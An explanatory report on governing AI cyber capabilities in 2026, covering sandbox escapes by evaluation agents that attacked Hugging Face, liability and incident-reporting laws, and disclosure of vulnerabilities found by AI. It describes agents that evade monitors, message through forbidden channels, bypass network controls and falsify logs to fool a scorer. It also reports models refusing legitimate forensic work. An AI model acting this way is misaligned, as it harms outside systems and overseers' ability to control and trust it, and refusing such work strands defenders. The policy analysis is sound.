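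OpenAI has since added a rule that Astra-class models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The rule's usefulness depends on the quality of the evaluation. In one of OpenAI's tests, based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding systems in 56% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in AISI's simulated exercises, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 32% of the time. OpenAI's test and AISI's exercises differ in many ways, but a lab that relied on OpenAI's result alone would have been too optimistic.

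Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors during sabotage tasks when told to try. The evidence comes largely from tests like these, and OpenAI reports that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol.

Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations and may also have paused some training. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* says the incidents led to a temporary halt in AI training, but it is an AI-generated summary and doesn't specify how long the halt lasted or which models it affected.

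### Whose intent counts when an agent breaks in?

Laws against hacking were written long before AI agents existed, on the assumption that a person does the hacking. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies when someone uses a computer with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised.

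The security expert Marcus Hutchins raised this problem soon after the Hugging Face attack, telling Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that breaking into a website is a crime only if the hacker does it knowingly. He thought OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face in particular, and called the law on AI-enabled hacking unclear.

At least one of the AI agents recognised in its reasoning that its attack might be unauthorised, but neither statute has a rule for transferring an AI model's state of mind, including any intent, to the company that runs it. A US company is normally criminally liable through the acts and intentions of its employees and other human agents. A court cannot convict the model itself, because it is not a legal person.

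A prosecutor would therefore have to look at the staff. Those who started the July evaluation intended the agents to break into test machines that OpenAI was entitled to attack. Under UK law, their intent would not need to be directed at a particular computer, but they would need to have known that the access was unauthorised. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

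Neither the US provision on recklessly causing damage nor the UK offence of recklessly impairing a computer fits a company that was careless about containing its own agent. The US provision applies only after intentional unauthorised access, and the UK offence requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised. The company's conduct might still seem reckless, because responders knew by 5 July that agents had broken into a shared service, and evaluations restarted two days later.

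If staff discovered that an agent was inside someone else's system and let it continue, their knowledge would be much easier to prove. This gives a lab a legal reason to stop a run as soon as it suspects a real intrusion. It also creates a bad incentive to monitor less, because a lab that monitors its agents closely is more likely to acquire the knowledge that could make it liable.

Victims may have better prospects in the civil courts, since a negligence claim does not require intent. A company in Hugging Face's position could cite the earlier warnings to argue that the lab failed to take reasonable care. It would also have to show that the lab owed it a duty of care and that the law allows it to recover its losses, which were mainly the costs of investigation and repair.

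AISI's case raises the same questions for a public body. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access but did not tell them to deceive anyone. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI briefed authorities, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on the day it detected the activity. Notifying authorities this quickly makes an intention to attack harder to believe, though it doesn't settle who is liable.

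### Laws written for frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. The law protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

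OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official response to this law and to the EU's code of practice. It counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are far below those in the company's voluntary policy. Its top two tiers for hacking repeat much of the wording of that policy's High and Critical levels. It also adds tiers for loss of control, which the voluntary policy lacks, though most of these are exploratory. The middle loss-of-control tier describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. Astra's evasion was only occasional, but it is a step toward this tier.

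This framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to the risk that internal models circumvent oversight. Agents that broke out of their sandbox would seem to qualify, but the framework gives no criteria for deciding which internal models it covers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

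Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, although the audits do not begin until 2028. An auditor could ask about internal tests that never appear in a product's safety report.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to manage severe risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents. They promise an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

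### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July 2026. Counting from that date gives these deadlines:

- 72 hours, the New York limit: 23 July
- 5 days, the EU code's limit for a serious cybersecurity breach: 25 July
- 15 days, the California limit: 4 August

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, so its deadline did not apply to the incident.

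California's law was in force, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- **Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury.** This did not happen.
- **A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.** The law sets this at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The known harm was far smaller.
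- **A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.** OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but nobody was hurt.
- **A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** This must happen outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the rule on deception could plausibly apply. The agents exchanged messages through forbidden channels, got past the controls on their internet access and falsified some of their activity records. ExploitGym tests whether agents can exploit software, not whether they will deceive OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations probably would not apply. OpenAI treated the attack as a warning that models could escape human control.

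OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to file a report. The agents falsified records mainly to fool a scorer, and OpenAI found that they had not changed the logs its monitors use. Exploiting a software flaw is also not necessarily deception. A cautious company would have filed a report, but the law did not clearly require one. California keeps these reports confidential, so the lack of a public report doesn't show that OpenAI didn't file one.

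The EU code fits the type of harm better because it mentions cyberattacks, but it is unclear which model to count. The AI Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market. The commercial GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

When a deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. A company might say it discovered the incident only when it understood what had happened, while a regulator might date the discovery to an earlier warning.

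| Date the clock starts | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July: staff find the break-in to Artifactory | 8 July | 20 July |
| 19 July: a security alert leads to the investigation | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

The 72-hour deadline, counted from the earliest start, would have fallen a day before the agents' first known action against an outsider. A report at that point might have led someone to ask why OpenAI was restarting the evaluations. With a 15-day limit, the report would have been due a week after the attack ended.

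OpenAI told the public on 21 July, sooner than any deadline counted from 20 July would have required. But its first statement was partly wrong, and the full technical report took another five weeks. Regulators who set short deadlines get warnings quickly but should expect corrections later.

A bill in Congress would leave a larger gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face attack. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report loss of control and models that hide their actions, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, so the bill as drafted might not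 require a report of it. The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the gap.

### The White House accord

The main federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord also covers existing systems.

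Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to deadlines for carrying it out. They are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord could bring auditors into these companies more than a year before Illinois requires them. But the companies are due to hire the auditors a month before the standards are ready, so the first contracts may not specify what the auditors should examine. For attacker agents, it matters whether the standards cover research and evaluation or only products. The July attack came from an evaluation, so an audit limited to released models could have missed it.

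### Are voluntary policies worth much?

Critics have long complained that the companies set their own tests and grade the results themselves. The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra that were against its interest, but objects that OpenAI defines the "Critical" threshold and assesses it on its own scale, so nobody outside can say how Astra compares with another developer's model. OpenAI still sets the threshold, but it has partly answered the complaint by letting outsiders test its claims. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, with rules on publication and disputes.

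Vague wording is another weakness. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the framework for addressing misalignment during internal use. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't say how sure OpenAI must be that they work. It also noted that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against misalignment. Under those rules, an agent that was High only in self-improvement would need better security but no specific safeguards against its own misconduct. The dispute over whether OpenAI halted Astra's development as promised suggests that the critique was right about the wording.

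A company can also change a voluntary promise when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if others didn't before it announced that it had met its AI research threshold. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The argument is serious, but any competitor can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. OpenAI has a similar escape clause. It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

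The framework makes OpenAI's leaders responsible for resources but doesn't set how many people must do the work, so it would allow the company to keep or disband its preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, the month of the attack. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The voluntary policies did have some effect. OpenAI delayed valuable training and restricted Astra before any law clearly required it to. The company now says that voluntary action is not enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, asks governments to support independent assessments and to require developers to secure the systems they control. A common legal standard would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which would weaken the case for escape clauses. The standard would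 protect outsiders from attacker agents only if it covered internal tests, where the existing laws and the Kill Switch bill are weakest.

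## How do labs decide what to release, and to whom?

Current laws leave labs largely free to decide what they publish from their attack research. The decision is rarely all or nothing, because a lab can release some parts of an attacker agent's work and keep others. OpenAI treated the parts of GPT-Red very differently:

| Part | What OpenAI did with it |
|---|---|
| **Idea** | Published it |
| **Training method** | Described it step by step in a paper |
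| **Sample attacks** | Published a selection, including eight chosen at random |
| **Strategy library** (here, attacks saved from training) | Used it to train and test GPT models, but did not publish the collection |
| **Weights** | Kept them inside the company |
| **Flaws found** | Disclosed those in the vending-machine agent |
| **Defended model** | Released GPT-5.6 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that OpenAI will not release the attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI says that keeping GPT-Red separate from deployed models keeps its "malicious capabilities" away from hostile users, while customers still benefit from a more robust GPT-5.6.

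Publishing the method is less risky than publishing the weights because the training run was expensive. Anyone with the weights could use the attacker without repeating the training, which a criminal with only the paper probably couldn't afford. A rival lab or a government could afford it, so the paper helps some capable attackers as well as other developers who want to protect their models.

The sample attacks show older GPT models doing things GPT-5.6 refuses to do. OpenAI therefore published them after it had a defence, much as a software company explains a flaw after issuing a patch.

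Outsiders can't use GPT-Red to repeat the tests behind OpenAI's robustness figures, and other developers can't try it on their own products.

### Restricted access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected outside organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic charged participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but committed $100 million in credits to cover their use.

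Anthropic did not release the model to everyone because, according to its May update *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their systems before a similar model became widely available.

About 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Part of that increase may be due to a more thorough search rather than a better model.

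These results are hard to check. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch what they find in their own products, so outsiders can measure only the work on open-source software.

Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals with a legitimate purpose, such as finding vulnerabilities or red teaming, use its publicly available models without some of the usual safeguards. Everyone else can use the same models with the safeguards on.

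ITPro reported that OpenAI also planned a trusted partner system so that only known groups could use its latest models for security work. Its models' scores on one capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a few months. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its most powerful hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

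Restricting a capability lets a lab sell the model to everyone, but the restriction fails if an ordinary user can jailbreak the model. Restricting access to the whole model avoids that problem, although someone could still steal a partner's login. Either way, the lab chooses who counts as a legitimate defender. A bank or a cloud company can easily show that it qualifies, but a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may find that harder.

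### Open release

DARPA required the finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge to release their systems as open-source software. Four of the seven systems were available when the contest ended. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them.

An attacker can use a system that finds and repairs flaws only to find them. DARPA's release makes sense if defenders gain more than attackers, since defenders can scan their own code before they publish it. It was also less risky than releasing GPT-Red would be, because the systems relied mainly on language models that people could already use.

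Academic researchers have released some attack tools openly and restricted access to others. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published code that generates jailbreaks automatically, along with their paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They warned the affected companies first, and argued that any dedicated team would have discovered the technique eventually. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built an agent that exploited 87% of a set of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the agent's prompts, so the team offered to share them on request. This makes casual misuse harder, but other researchers need permission to repeat the experiment exactly.

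### When agents find flaws faster than people can fix them

Security researchers usually handle a newly found flaw through coordinated disclosure. They privately tell the software's maintainer, conventionally allow 90 days for a repair, and then publish. If a patch comes sooner, they publish about 45 days after its release so that users have time to install it. The delay protects users, and the deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring the report.

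The system depends on people having time to check each report and write a fix. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results. By 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
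| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12%. Even if all those patches came after Glasswing began, that is only about three a day. At that pace, the other 4,458 would take about four more years, not counting any flaws Claude finds in the meantime. The estimate is rough because many reports were recent, some may be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Still, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

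The backlog is itself a security risk, because a list of real, unpatched flaws would be extremely useful to anyone who stole it. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without an outside check. The other 1,862 came from the 6,009 findings that the security firms had judged to be real. Maintainers probably already knew about some of the remaining 4,147, but Anthropic says it is holding many confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report.

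#### Are the findings worth the trouble?

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, argues that the project has produced too little for the work it creates. VulnCheck counted 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. It also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

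Cornelißen thinks this criticism is partly right but partly misreads Anthropic's figures. VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes, for example, covers only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the company's dashboard shows 629 patches. The low number of exploited flaws is also weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, since the project's purpose is to fix them before attackers use them.

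The curl result and Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real seem to conflict, but they could both be right. The 94.2% rate comes from outside firms, which count a flaw as real even if the maintainer won't fix it. VulnCheck links the curl reports to Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers Claude's reports along with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). VulnCheck makes a good point that the scanner leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

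Some companies are trying to share that work. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies that merges duplicate reports and sends them to maintainers in batches. By June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches for 500 projects. Anthropic also plans to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them, and getting the patches installed.

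#### Shorter deadlines

Despite the backlog, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the 90-day deadline for maintainers to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. The new deadlines apply to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, and maintainers who are making progress may get a 14-day extension. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details.

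The case for shorter deadlines is that secrecy now protects users for less time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. If so, a long private repair period may give users a false sense of safety.

But volunteers may not be able to work three times faster. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. This will help maintainers, but the deadline starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw. If it reports more slowly, some of the delay happens before the deadline starts, while the flaw stays open.

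### The cryptography findings

Coordinated disclosure works less well when no maintainer can repair the flaw. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately exposed weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The problem lies in the mathematics of those methods, so a software patch can't remove it, and users have to switch to different cryptography.

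The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the public faces no immediate threat, but urge everyone to adopt the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

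Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most software flaws. A maintainer usually needs the details of a flaw to repair it, but an organisation can switch to the new standards without knowing how to break the old ones. Publishing the methods now would mainly help attackers, who could use them against anyone who hasn't switched.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two other results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk.

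Publication also let others check the work. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem.

Outsiders can't check the December findings in the same way. The labs reported them to the US government, which then called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. But independent cryptographers can't assess how serious the weaknesses are or work out which systems should switch first.

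Official warnings made these decisions harder. On 2 December, three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. More detail might have prevented some of the alarm, but it could also have shown attackers where to look.

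The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) raises a different objection, that two labs and the officials they consult are becoming the private owners of knowledge about where the internet's cryptography fails. The concern is reasonable because the NSA's job includes breaking into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. Nothing published suggests that anyone has used the findings to break into communications, but outsiders would have little chance of knowing.

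Anthropic's disclosure ledger for software flaws shows that a lab can keep details secret and still let outsiders check some of its claims. Before it reveals a flaw, the company publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the details. The hash gives attackers nothing useful. When the details come out, anyone can confirm that they match the hash, which proves that Anthropic had them when it posted the hash. The hash doesn't prove that an unrevealed flaw is real or serious. The December statement included nothing similar.

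### When safeguards block the defenders

Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack is the best-known example of restrictions hindering a defender. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work".

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, the Chinese company Z.ai had released it on 16 June, a month before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

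By running the model on its own machines, Hugging Face also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. This mattered more than Hugging Face could have known, because a victim that sends evidence to an outside AI company has to trust that company, and the attack turned out to have come from a leading AI provider's own agents.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes the political irony that an American company's model attacked another American company, which used a Chinese model to investigate. If US labs restrict their models too tightly, defenders may come to depend on foreign developers whose decisions they can't influence.

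Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. It advises defenders to prepare for emergencies by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Trusted access could also have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand, but it would not have kept the evidence in-house.

The case supports having some capable open-weight models, but it is weak evidence for releasing the strongest attackers. Hugging Face needed a model that could read attack logs without refusing, not one that could find new flaws in browsers or write prompt injections as well as GPT-Red. After an open-weight release, the developer also can't recall downloaded copies or stop people from removing the model's safeguards.

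### How long does withholding help?

The best open-weight models trail the leading private ones by months, so keeping a model private mostly delays wider access to similar capabilities. Anthropic said in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. In June, intelligence agencies warned that the timeline for AI-powered attacks "is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter in August with much the same warning.

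Suppose the lead is six months. Whether that is long enough depends on what defenders have to do:

| Defensive task | Time needed | Done within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | About two weeks on average | Yes |
| Complete a standard 90-day disclosure | Three months | Yes |
| Move Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems to post-quantum cryptography | Up to about seven months from the announcement | Mostly |
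| Patch all the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by November | About four years at the recent pace | No |

A delay therefore helps a lot when somebody is ready to fix a particular flaw. It helps much less with a growing backlog of flaws, unless defenders use the time to speed up repairs. Users also have to install the patches, which takes longer than writing them.

Other people may find the same flaws during the delay. The number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 by November. VulnCheck had warned that the longer the delay, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaws first. Some duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, so the figure doesn't measure rediscovery precisely. It also leaves out attackers who find the same flaws, because they have no reason to report them.

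The cryptography findings support the same conclusion, because two labs separately found weaknesses within a few months, though not necessarily the same ones. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a good reason to look for weaknesses early, but it also means that withholding the methods can't protect the old systems for long.

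GPT-Red may stay ahead of open-weight models for longer than an ordinary model would, because reproducing it takes a strong base model, suitable training environments and enough computing power for a very large training run. The published method removes some of the guesswork but does little to reduce these requirements. However, general models are becoming better attackers without special training, so an imitator may eventually need much less of that training.

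Withholding a model also gives some defenders more time to prepare than others. Glasswing partners could search their software with Mythos Preview months before comparable models became widely available. Organisations outside the programme had to rely on weaker models or wait for patches from their suppliers, many of whom are the maintainers who were asking for fewer reports.
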